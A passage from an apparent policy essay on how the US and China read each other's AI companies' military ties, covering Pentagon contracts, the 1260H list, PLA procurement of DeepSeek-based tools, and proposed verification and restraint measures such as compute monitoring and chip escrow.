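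In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao measured the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo's release using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines other data series into a comparison that matches the real trend before an event and treats any later gap between the two as the event's effect. After the release, the Chinese military published significantly more about military AI than the comparison predicts.

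Xiao also read the researchers' writing and found that they used DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. The dissertation concludes that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". Patell and Guest quote this conclusion to argue that rivals may believe in close links between American companies and the government even where few exist.

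*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* offers similar evidence. It examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by officers, defense engineers and academics. Ninety of them mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The most cited and most downloaded article analyzes AlphaGo's military potential.

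Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, wrote elsewhere in 2016 that a country which fell behind in "intelligentized" warfare might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so in a war. In January 2025, half a year before the Pentagon's awards to four frontier developers, *PLA Daily* published a full-page article on AGI and warfare by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, apparently the same Hu. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026) notes that the article attracted almost no attention in the West. The PLA was considering AGI's military implications well before the partnerships became prominent.

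These findings have limits. The 140 articles all have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, so the sample would miss any expert who thought AlphaGo had no military importance. The Pentagon had also already announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014, and many Chinese strategists understood it as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. Without that strategy, AlphaGo might have alarmed the PLA less.

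More importantly, Xiao's evidence is mainly about capabilities, whereas civilian control is supposed to reveal intentions. A Chinese officer might believe that the Pentagon could use DeepMind's methods in a war and still be mildly relieved that the American government hadn't taken over the laboratory. The studies don't rule out such relief, but they make it unlikely that private ownership led many Chinese officers to leave American companies out of their calculations.

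Cheung and Mahnken (2022), in *The Grand Race for Techno-Security Leadership*, attribute China's push for military innovation partly to its growing concern since the late 1990s about foreign threats, above all from the United States. They add that this concern has intensified under Xi Jinping. Cheung also wrote a book on the same theme, which IGCC's *Innovate to Dominate* describes as a study of where national security, innovation and economic development converge.

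Cheung and Mahnken write about the United States in general, so they don't show that Beijing specifically feared American technology companies. But they also describe a Pentagon that by 2022 had become isolated from much of the most innovative commercial industry, and a partnership between government and business that had become strained. If that distance reassured Beijing, China's fears should have eased in those years, or at least grown more slowly. Instead they got worse. Disputes over trade, Taiwan and much else were also getting worse, so the distance may have had some effect, but it must have been small.

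The strongest evidence on the other side is ChinaTalk's judgment that the dispute was a heavy blow to many people in China who had looked to the United States as a place where a safety-focused company could resist the state. Its example is Weijin Research, an independent Chinese firm that had praised Anthropic's caution as a commercial strength before the dispute and later asked whether any technology company was truly safe in such a political climate. These people seem to have lost a sincere belief. But they were analysts and technologists who worried mostly about business and talent, and there is no sign that Chinese military planners had shared that belief.

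The distance between AI companies and the American state may have reassured mainly those observers who weren't very afraid to begin with, as in the experiments by Kertzer and colleagues.

### Did Chinese policy change?

Statements are easy to make, so a change in Chinese policy soon after the partnerships would be much better evidence that the partnerships mattered. But China was already moving in the same direction, which makes any such change hard to attribute to them.

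China's national AI plan dates from July 2017. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* links it to AlphaGo, the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy and two White House reports on AI from 2016, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. One of the plan's six main tasks was to integrate military and civilian AI. China had therefore responded to American AI with a far-reaching plan years before any frontier developer signed a large Pentagon contract.

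China's military also started buying AI early. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of warfare, and that some of the systems it wanted would support commanders' decisions. The PLA's interest in such systems is also a reason to be skeptical of Jiang Bin's complaint that the United States lets AI influence decisions in war.

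In 2025, the PLA started using models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes this as only a matter of time, given China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military technology development. The PLA did not need an American example to adopt a good domestic model.

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers also use the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for China's own defense (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). These researchers benefit from the American companies' openness, whatever they think of the companies' independence. They would find a sealed government program more frightening and much less useful.

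In October 2025, three months after the Pentagon's awards, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argued that Chinese leaders had come to treat AGI as a sovereign capability. The state builds computing centers and funds research, and companies such as Alibaba are expected to use the results. The Jamestown Foundation attributes this policy to Beijing's wish for technological self-reliance, though the timing would also fit the theory that the partnerships provoked a response.

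Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer a broader alternative explanation in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They find that Chinese AI policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how Chinese leaders see the country's technological level and economic position. That would explain a more confident policy after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, regardless of what the Pentagon was buying.

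China responded more clearly in diplomacy. According to the Cairo Review, a dialogue between the two governments on frontier AI was under discussion when their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, primarily because of Mythos. Mythos was a private company's model, and its skill at hacking put it on the agenda. Beijing appears to have reacted more to the model's abilities than to any contract.

So the partnerships have not clearly caused any visible Chinese policy. This is weaker evidence that they had no effect than it sounds, because the Pentagon's 2025 awards are less than a year and a half old, military programs take years to change course, and China would keep the most sensitive changes secret. A count like Xiao's, covering the months before and after July 2025, would be a fairer test.

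The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese military, at least, had little reassurance to lose. The partnerships may have weakened reassurance among Chinese scholars and technologists who still saw a line between commercial and military AI, but even there the loss can't have been very large. In the earlier illustration, seeing civilian control raised a government's confidence in American intentions from 20% to only about 24%, so losing that signal entirely would lower its confidence by about 4 points.

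The partnerships could still have increased the danger, because they can alarm a rival even if it had no earlier reassurance to lose. The rival in the earlier example put its risk of subjugation at 10% and would go to war above 12%. It had assumed a 40% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage if one were possible. If closer ties between companies and the military raised that figure to 50%, its estimate of the risk would rise to 12.5%, even if its view of American intentions hadn't changed.

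### How each side could misread the other

The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay argues that the biggest danger is how the US and Chinese governments interpret each other. Each is tightening its authority over privately owned developers but tends to see the other's soft nationalization as outright militarization. Chinese analysts take the Anthropic dispute, and the presence of the company's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will put its security claims ahead of private values. American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalized already.

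According to the essay, both views may be accurate, but they leave out that the two governments face the same problem. Frontier AI is a commercial product, a scientific tool, a military aid and a source of cyber and biological risks. Even a government with no plans for conquest would want some say over such a technology.

The misreading can then become self-fulfilling, even if neither government wants dominance. For example, Washington might ask to test a powerful model before release because it is worried about hackers. Beijing might see this as American security agencies getting a new weapon first, and tighten its ties with its own developers. American officials might then conclude that Chinese companies are arms of the state and demand more access to American models.

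The companies' language can make this worse. Several American executives have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, or put it in the same category of risk. Americans may hear this as a warning or a sales pitch, but if Chinese officials assume that the companies and the government already work closely together, they may take it as a statement of what Washington intends. The essay is especially critical of Anthropic for combining the case for safety with the case for an American lead over China. That combination gives Chinese officials reason to suspect that safety rules are a way of holding China back.

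The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, saying that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The essay predicts that Beijing will probably see this more as further evidence that American developers belong to a national security network of cloud companies, intelligence agencies and military customers than as a safety dispute. This is one author's forecast, not a record of what Chinese officials said, but it fits how Chinese commentators had treated the Pentagon dispute.

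A Chinese analyst who saw a safety test as preparation for war might well be misreading it, but one who concluded that the American military uses commercial models for intelligence, hacking and choosing targets would be correct. The same agencies can be involved in both safety testing and military use. The NSA defends American government networks and also attacks foreign ones, and according to the essay it was probably involved in the Fable 5 decision. When such an agency gets early access to a model, an observer in Beijing can't tell whether it is looking for flaws to repair or flaws to exploit, and it may well be doing both.

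## How does the United States read China's privately owned AI companies?

American officials also have to judge a rival's private companies, because such companies build most of China's frontier AI. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. If commercial ownership reassured rivals, Washington would worry less about these companies than about a state laboratory. Outsiders can check Washington's views more easily than Beijing's, because the US government publishes lists of the Chinese companies it distrusts.

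### Military-civil fusion and the power to command

China's leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry since the late 1970s, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007, works more in the other direction. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025) explains that it aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to make a sluggish arms industry compete with newcomers. Xi Jinping's government made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s. Officials now use the term less in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

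Much of the policy consists of letting private companies sell to the military. As Kot recounts, the government formally allowed them to compete for defense contracts in 2005, and the PLA opened a website for its procurement notices in 2015. Progress was slow at first, with fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies doing military work in 2016, according to official figures. The policy is therefore evidence of what Beijing wants, but not of how far any particular company has gone along with it.

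The Chinese state also has ways to make companies cooperate. In *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) stresses the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges all organizations and citizens to help with intelligence work. In addition to the model registration and security reviews mentioned earlier, regulators can demand access to training data and model parameters. Some of the state's influence is financial. The government holds a golden share and a board seat in a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the AI developer Zhipu earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises.

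Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal grounds or the political freedom to refuse the Communist Party. He is probably right about open refusal. Anthropic publicly defied the Pentagon and then sued it, and no Chinese frontier developer is known to have done anything similar. But the Party's power to command a company doesn't mean it has used that power, and companies can delay without openly refusing. Remler also acknowledges that practical friction slows the military's adoption of civilian technology.

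### From judging buyers to judging a country

American officials once found the commercial form of Chinese companies fairly reassuring. Kot traces this through US rules on exports to China, which show whom they trusted.

For two decades after China entered the Korean War, the United States banned nearly all trade with it because it assumed anything China gained would eventually help its army. In the 1980s, when the two countries had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, the United States sold China some military equipment. Whether a Chinese buyer was civilian mattered little until after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when the United States stopped arms sales but American companies still wanted to sell computers and electronics.

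The solution was to distinguish between civilian and military buyers. Rules introduced in 1996 limited how powerful a computer American companies could sell to China without a license, and the limit for civilian buyers was three and a half times as high as the limit for military buyers. The distinction looked workable because the Communist Party was accepting private entrepreneurs and giving managers of state-owned firms more independence. The approach was still in place in 2020, when American companies exported about $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China, 97.9% of it without a license.

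This is better evidence that commercial control can reassure a rival than anything in the Cold War cases, but it has two weaknesses. American companies profited from the trade, and European competitors would have made many of the sales in their place, so Washington had reasons to feel reassured that were unrelated to the evidence. Kot also thinks American officials were overconfident. The Chinese government kept its main means of controlling business, and some arms makers reorganized themselves as ordinary-looking corporations to buy foreign technology.

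American trust fell sharply under Xi. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American technology. Kot sorted the Chinese entries by the main reason the government gave:

| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diversion of goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
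| Human rights abuses | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for 66% of the increase. These figures are counts of accusations, though, and officials sometimes had other motives. When they listed the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, they mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, and Kot thinks they also wanted leverage in trade talks.

In October 2022, the US government largely stopped distinguishing military from civilian Chinese buyers of the most advanced chips. Its new rules covered the whole country and applied even to ordinary commercial products, so a private Chinese AI laboratory with no military customers lost access to the best chips, as the army did.

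Kot attributes this shift to the growing difficulty of telling China's civilian and military sectors apart. But Washington may simply have become more afraid of China, and Kot doesn't make the comparison described earlier that could rule this out.

The 1990s offer weak support for Kot's argument. Relations between China and the United States worsened after Tiananmen, the Soviet collapse removed their common enemy, and the two countries came close to a confrontation over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. Yet Washington relaxed its export rules during those years. If hostility alone had driven policy, Washington should have tightened them. The evidence is weak because America's allies had lost interest in restricting trade with China, and China was a much weaker military rival then than it is now.

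Some later evidence favors the alternative. Military-civil fusion can't explain why the United States has also fought a trade war with China over many goods that have no military use. Both explanations are probably partly right. Xi's policies added to American officials' doubts about Chinese companies, and the officials had more reason to act on those doubts as they grew more afraid of China.

### The Pentagon's list of military companies

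A 2021 law requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. It added 65 entities on June 8, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). They included Alibaba, the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026) reported that the list had grown to 188 entities and now covered well-known private companies outside the traditional defense sector. Listed companies can still do business in the United States, but they cannot win Pentagon contracts.

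The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives short reasons for listing individual companies. Earlier lists gave none, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), apart from a version that the Pentagon published in February and quickly withdrew. The table shows the reasons for eight of China's leading AI developers.

| Developer | Ownership | Pentagon's published reason, June 2026 |
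|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Publicly traded | Affiliation with the industry ministry and, indirectly, with the agency that manages state-owned companies |
| Baidu | Publicly traded | Same as Alibaba |
| Tencent | Publicly traded | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| ByteDance | Private, with a state golden share in a subsidiary | Not on the list |
| DeepSeek | Private, owned by a hedge fund | Not on the list |
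| MiniMax | Publicly traded | Not on the list |
| Moonshot | Private | Not on the list |
| Zhipu | Publicly traded, with state-backed investors | Not on the list |

The notice relies on Alibaba's and Baidu's ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian ministry that oversees technology and industrial policy, and mentions no military contracts for either company. Those ties are legally sufficient because the law counts affiliation with the ministry as a contribution to military-civil fusion, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains. The Pentagon listed Unitree partly because the Chinese government had named it a "Little Giant", a title for small, innovative companies that matter to China's supply chains.

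American developers would easily qualify for a Chinese list with rules similar to the Pentagon's. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted awards directly from the Pentagon in 2025, and OpenAI has agreed to place engineers in military commands. The case against OpenAI would be much simpler than the one the Pentagon has published against Alibaba.

The Pentagon may know more than it has said, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of its list. Absence from the list also doesn't clear a company, because the law covers only companies that operate in the United States. Zhipu, for instance, has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025 for allegedly aiding China's military modernization.

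Diplomacy seems to have affected the list's timing, as the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing between the February and June versions. DLA Piper found the two versions almost identical, so Washington's view of the companies had evidently not changed much while the list was on hold. The administration is also divided over them. President Trump had said in January that Chinese carmakers such as BYD would be welcome to build factories in the United States.

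The additions pleased American critics of China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, called them a warning shot at Beijing and Wall Street in its *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026). The Chinese embassy accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", and China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied", as CNA's *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms* (2026) reported. On June 22, Beijing announced sanctions on ten American companies with military ties.

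Alibaba sued the Pentagon over its listing that week. It told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). In court, it argued that the listing had "no basis in fact or law" (Associated Press, *Alibaba sues the U.S. Defense Department*, 2026). American courts generally defer to the Pentagon on these listings, so a defeat for Alibaba would be weak evidence that it does military work.

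### Who sells AI to the PLA?

Procurement records are better evidence of what Chinese companies do. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used language models to find the relevant notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They found that 1,560 organizations won at least one contract, and looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

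Nearly three-quarters of these 338 organizations were companies that reported no state ownership, which the study calls nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and many advertised products for both civilian and military customers. Private ownership doesn't keep a Chinese technology company out of military work.

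But the largest suppliers were mostly established ones. Of the top 15 organizations, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties, led by state groups that make military electronics, rockets and weapons. There were many newcomers, but they won only about three contracts each.

Most of the contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. By comparison, the Pentagon's awards to four frontier developers in July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling, and the Chinese figure leaves out classified contracts, which may be much larger.

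The study has two other limits as evidence about AI laboratories. It relied on companies' own statements about their ownership, and McFaul and colleagues think many of the nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state. It also defined AI broadly enough to include self-driving vehicles, logistics systems and virtual reality, so an American analyst can learn very little about a company that trains frontier models from one that sells the PLA a warehouse robot.

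### Selling a model and publishing one

DeepSeek's models appear in Chinese military procurement. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of PLA documents from about six months of 2025 in which the military explicitly requested tools based on them. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners was 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province that builds computing equipment around Huawei's chips and can take on classified projects.

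The contractors that the Jamestown Foundation describes are separate from DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a contractor can download a model, adapt it and sell the result to the army without DeepSeek's permission or knowledge. OpenAI, by contrast, signs its contract with the Pentagon directly and sends its own engineers.

Direct help to the PLA is much stronger evidence of a laboratory's intentions than the PLA's use of its model. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese laboratory works closely with the PLA. The PLA would probably adopt a good free model in any case, say with a 95% chance if the laboratory works closely with it and a 90% chance if not. Learning that the PLA uses the model should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 31%. Suppose the analyst learns instead that the laboratory sent engineers to a military command.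 If half of the laboratories that work closely with the PLA would be seen doing this, and only 5% of the others, the estimate should rise from 30% to about 81%.

Military use of a model can be misleading evidence about its developer. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in July that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A repost of the story, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), adds that the researchers often did this to make smaller, specialized models that could run on their own computers. Nobody would conclude from this that OpenAI and Anthropic work for the PLA, and the same caution should apply to DeepSeek when the only evidence is that the PLA uses its models.

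DeepSeek faces a more direct accusation. In June 2025, an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that the company was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations and had provided services to PLA research institutions. Reuters couldn't verify this. If it is true, DeepSeek supplies the military as well as publishing free models.

How the PLA got the model matters much less for judging military strength, because American forces would face the same systems whether or not DeepSeek had been paid. Chinese military researchers value DeepSeek's models because the models need relatively little computing power and run on Chinese chips. The researchers hope to use them in drones, electronic warfare and command systems.

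A developer that publishes a model also gives up the power to refuse it to a military, which is the main protection private developers could offer a rival. Anthropic could at least withhold its next model from the Pentagon, an option a developer loses if it publishes everything. But American analysts can download and test the same model that the PLA starts from, so an open release gives the Chinese military no secret lead, although the PLA's later modifications stay hidden.

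Some PLA researchers also have doubts about DeepSeek's models, which suggests the company didn't design them for the PLA. The Jamestown Foundation cites complaints that one model is too large for small drones and that a smaller one sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Other researchers worry that enemies could exploit the published code.

### How military are China's frontier laboratories?

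Remler's CNAS report makes a strong case that Chinese AI threatens the United States. It argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between the state, the military and the private sector, so that any company can serve as an instrument of state power. As evidence of military use, it cites the PLA's growing adoption of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and patents from Beihang University, a PLA research partner, that use DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions.

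Nearly all of this evidence concerns how military institutions use the models, and very little of it shows frontier laboratories doing military work. Remler illustrates how quickly a frontier model can become useful in war with the American military's reported use of Claude to choose targets in Iran.

Skeptics can therefore argue that there is no public evidence of deep military involvement by China's frontier laboratories. Kot wrote in May 2025 that the public evidence linking DeepSeek and other Chinese technology companies to the PLA was limited. Most of the evidence that has come out since then concerns the PLA's use of their models. The exceptions are the official's accusation against DeepSeek and the American government's listing of Zhipu, but neither came with much published proof.

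On the public record, American frontier developers have closer direct ties to their military than Chinese developers do. The real difference may be smaller, or Chinese developers may even have the closer ties. American courts, reporters and the Pentagon press office reveal such ties, while a Chinese laboratory could do classified work for years without the public finding out. The lack of evidence should make an American analyst somewhat less confident that Chinese laboratories work for the PLA, but it can't rule this out.

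Remler and the skeptics are also partly answering different questions, since the skeptics ask what the laboratories do now and Remler is more concerned with what the party could make them do. An American government that fears a decisive strategic advantage has good reason to care more about Remler's question. A laboratory's lack of military customers today would offer little protection if the party could demand the laboratory's best model as soon as that model became decisive.

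A Chinese company has almost no way to reassure Washington by its own conduct. Even if Alibaba could prove that it had never done military work, the Pentagon's published reasons for listing it would still apply, because they are based on its ties to civilian state bodies. A large Chinese technology company can hardly avoid dealing with the ministry that regulates its industry.

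## What would make a promise of civilian control believable?

A company like Alibaba can do little by its own conduct to reassure a foreign government, so a believable promise of civilian control would have to come from the state. A rival would still have reason to doubt that promise, because the state might be running a secret program alongside the civilian one, or might take over the civilian program once its results were valuable enough.

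Patell and Guest divide the first problem in two, following a 2025 paper on AI verification by Baker and colleagues. A rival has to check claims about the AI systems it knows of and satisfy itself that no other powerful systems exist. The tools for checking known systems are fairly new, and the task is hardest when developers want to keep their methods secret. Ruling out unknown systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Patell and Guest also cite Harack and colleagues (2025) on how hard it is to verify a negative claim about AI, such as the claim that no secret program exists.

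Even if a rival knew exactly what a state was training today, it wouldn't know who would control the model next month, because finished models are so easy to copy.

### A ban on classified training

If the United States and China each pledged not to train frontier models in classified programs, they would first have to agree on what counts as a frontier model. The simplest measure is the amount of computation used to train it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a closely related agreement, under which a country could exceed a set amount of computation in a training run only if it declared the run in advance and let monitors watch. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if it found discrepancies.

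Under this rule, as under a cap on the size of data centers, inspectors would not have to work out what a training run was for. The rule would prevent secret training, but a company could still declare a run, let monitors watch, and build the model to an army's specifications.

The table sets out what monitors would need to observe, partly following Daley's account.

| What to observe | Who would reveal it | What else a rival would learn | What doubt would remain |
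|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, cloud companies, export-control agencies | How fast the country could mobilize computing power, and where supplies run short | Smuggled chips, and chips in third countries |
| Power | Satellites, electricity companies | How reliable the country's data centers are | Several smaller sites could share one run |
| Facilities | Satellites, site operators, visiting inspectors | Which data centers support military or intelligence work | The same cluster can serve both chatbot customers and spies |
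| Staff | Employers, publications, whistleblowers | Which researchers are worth recruiting or bribing | Engineers can do secret work while on a company's payroll |
| Training runs | Developers' logs, or chips that certify how they were used | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and when its next model is due | Better algorithms could produce a frontier model below the threshold |

Large training runs are fairly easy to notice because they need many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and they leave evidence before the model is finished. But Daley points out that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, they learn of it too late to give warning. Suppose a secret run lasts four months and monitors have a 30% chance of discovering it each month. They have about a 76% chance of finding it before it ends. But if the rival needs two months to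 respond before the model is ready, only discoveries in the first two months help, and the chance of useful warning falls to 51%.

The threshold would also go out of date. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after three years a training run one-eighth the size would produce an equally good model. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. And an army could secretly fine-tune a declared civilian model, since fine-tuning would normally stay far below the threshold.

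The pledge would therefore work best against a new Manhattan Project with its own giant data center, and much less well against a small classified team that started with a company's model.

### How better monitoring can get in the way

Daley argues that better monitoring, the obvious response to these gaps, can make agreement harder. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

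AI would make monitors better at both detecting violations and spying. Software that can spot a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking compliance records, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A rival state could also store the records and analyze them later with better AI. A state that fears this will hand over less, which makes its rival less sure that the state is complying. The rival then asks for more access, and the state becomes more worried about spying.

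Better monitoring can lead a government to reject an agreement if it also makes leaks more damaging. In a made-up example, a government gains one point from an agreement for every 10% chance of catching a cheat. The current monitoring system would catch 60% of cheats and leak secrets worth 4 points, so signing is worth 2 points. Better software would catch 80% of cheats but leak secrets worth 9 points. Signing would then leave the government 1 point worse off, so it refuses.

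Domestic politics can make this worse. Opponents of the test ban could point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that suited them. Critics of an AI agreement could do the same with every imaginable way of hiding a training run.

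Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring systems should separate the facts that prove compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have found a way to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement with a hostile state. Daley also suggests testing monitoring methods jointly before governments settle on their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the monitoring of nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

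Daley's argument depends on both countries preferring warning to surprise. This is plausible if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, but a country in the lead that expected a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to let its rival monitor it. The pledge would therefore be easiest to agree on when there was least to fear. It might still be worth pursuing, because governments could set up the monitoring during what may be years of uncertainty about whether a decisive lead is possible.

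### Making a takeover harder

Even perfect monitoring of training wouldn't stop a government from seizing a company's finished model. To reassure a rival that it won't do this, a government would have to give up some of its power in a way that foreigners could see and that it couldn't quickly undo. The table gives rough judgments of six ways to do this or to make secret military work harder.

| Measure | Cost to the government | What a rival could see | How easily the government could reverse it |
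|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the terms of defense contracts | Low | The terms, except in classified contracts | Easily, by signing new contracts |
| Banning the requisition of models | Moderate | The law | Repeal needs Congress, but a president could interpret the law narrowly |
| Opening up special access programs | Low | The new rules, but not the programs | Easily, unless Congress puts the rules into law |
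| Wider congressional oversight | Moderate, because decisions take longer | The law, but not the secret briefings | Repeal needs Congress |
| Keeping AI chips abroad | High | The chips and the buildings | With difficulty |
| Joining an "AI cartel" | Moderate | Marked military systems and the results of audits | A member could cheat by leaving off the marks |

Publishing the government's contracts with AI companies would let other governments see whether officials have a say in how the companies train their models. Reporters currently have to sue to get these documents, and the copies they receive are heavily redacted. But a rival that read the full text might become more worried, because the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use" clauses.

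A ban on requisitioning models would address takeovers directly. Congress could exempt AI models from the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, and give companies an explicit right to refuse military work. But the government would lose a power it might want in a real emergency.

But presidents have found ways around similar limits. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. Patell and Guest note that the government has argued that some operations, such as the 2011 air strikes in Libya, didn't count as hostilities. A president who thought superintelligence was weeks away might well find a similar argument for taking over a company. China could pass its own ban on requisition, but few American officials would trust it, because Chinese companies have no clearly independent court they could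 ask to enforce it.

The Pentagon might use special access programs to hide new weapons it developed with AI. Patell and Guest suggest three changes. The Pentagon could stop granting AI-derived programs the waivers that keep most of Congress uninformed. It could declare that it would use AI-derived weapons from these programs only in response to aggression. And it could involve the under secretary for policy, who helps oversee the programs, in diplomacy. If the need for reassurance became great enough, Congress could ban the waivers for some kinds of AI-derived weapons.

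Patell and Guest warn that such changes could lead a rival to suspect new weapons, because it might wonder why the Pentagon was suddenly writing rules for them. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States is close to having such a weapon, and that Washington would be twice as likely to change the rules if it were close than if it were not. Seeing the change should raise the rival's estimate to about 18%. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the new weapon could easily be one that falls far short of giving the United States a decisive advantage. The government could also reduce the risk by changing the rules early, as part of a wider reform, before it had any particular weapon to hide.

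Wider congressional oversight would partly address the fear that a later president might abandon restraint. Patell and Guest propose having the president consult Congress before any first strike and closing gaps in the law on covert action. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can currently limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, and can extend that limit after 180 days.

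The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so this definition might not cover it. Congress passed neither this bill nor two related ones from 2021 and 2023. Congressional oversight might also do little to reassure Beijing, since members of Congress answer to American voters and might not turn down an easy victory.

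Keeping chips abroad would bind a government more tightly. Under this proposal, the United States would put a significant number of its AI chips in a country it had little control over. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment to restraint. Patell and Guest call this escrow, after the practice of leaving money with a third party until both sides keep their bargain. The United States would lose little as long as it kept its commitment, which makes this one of the few natural examples of a reducible cost.

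If half of a developer's chips were abroad and the host switched them off, a four-month training run might take about eight months, which would give rivals more time to respond to a takeover. Escrow would protect a finished model less, because the government could copy the model home before the shutdown, though it would then have fewer chips to run it on.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government might be politically impossible, and that a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests the milder option of developing AI through a group of countries. Mueller thinks this might reassure Beijing even if China weren't a member, provided allies seemed likely to restrain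 the United States. The allies could do that only if they had a real say, such as a veto over military use.

Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel", in the same collection, is meant instead to make military AI easier to recognize, because they think attempts to control AI itself will fail. The leading states and companies would join, and might agree to put cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and require that people be able to follow and audit the systems' decisions. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to get advanced military AI from its members.

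Companies would join partly to avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry, for example, took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when staying out could have cost it $600 million a year.

The cartel could make AI-guided missiles and drones easier to tell from civilian machines. It would do much less to expose a secret frontier program, because a state that wanted to hide one would leave off the marks. Vaynman and Volpe also think the cartel could work only if reaching AGI first didn't bring an overwhelming advantage and cheating brought only small, short-lived gains. Like Daley's agreement, it would be least likely to work if a decisive advantage were possible.

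### Would any military accept such limits?

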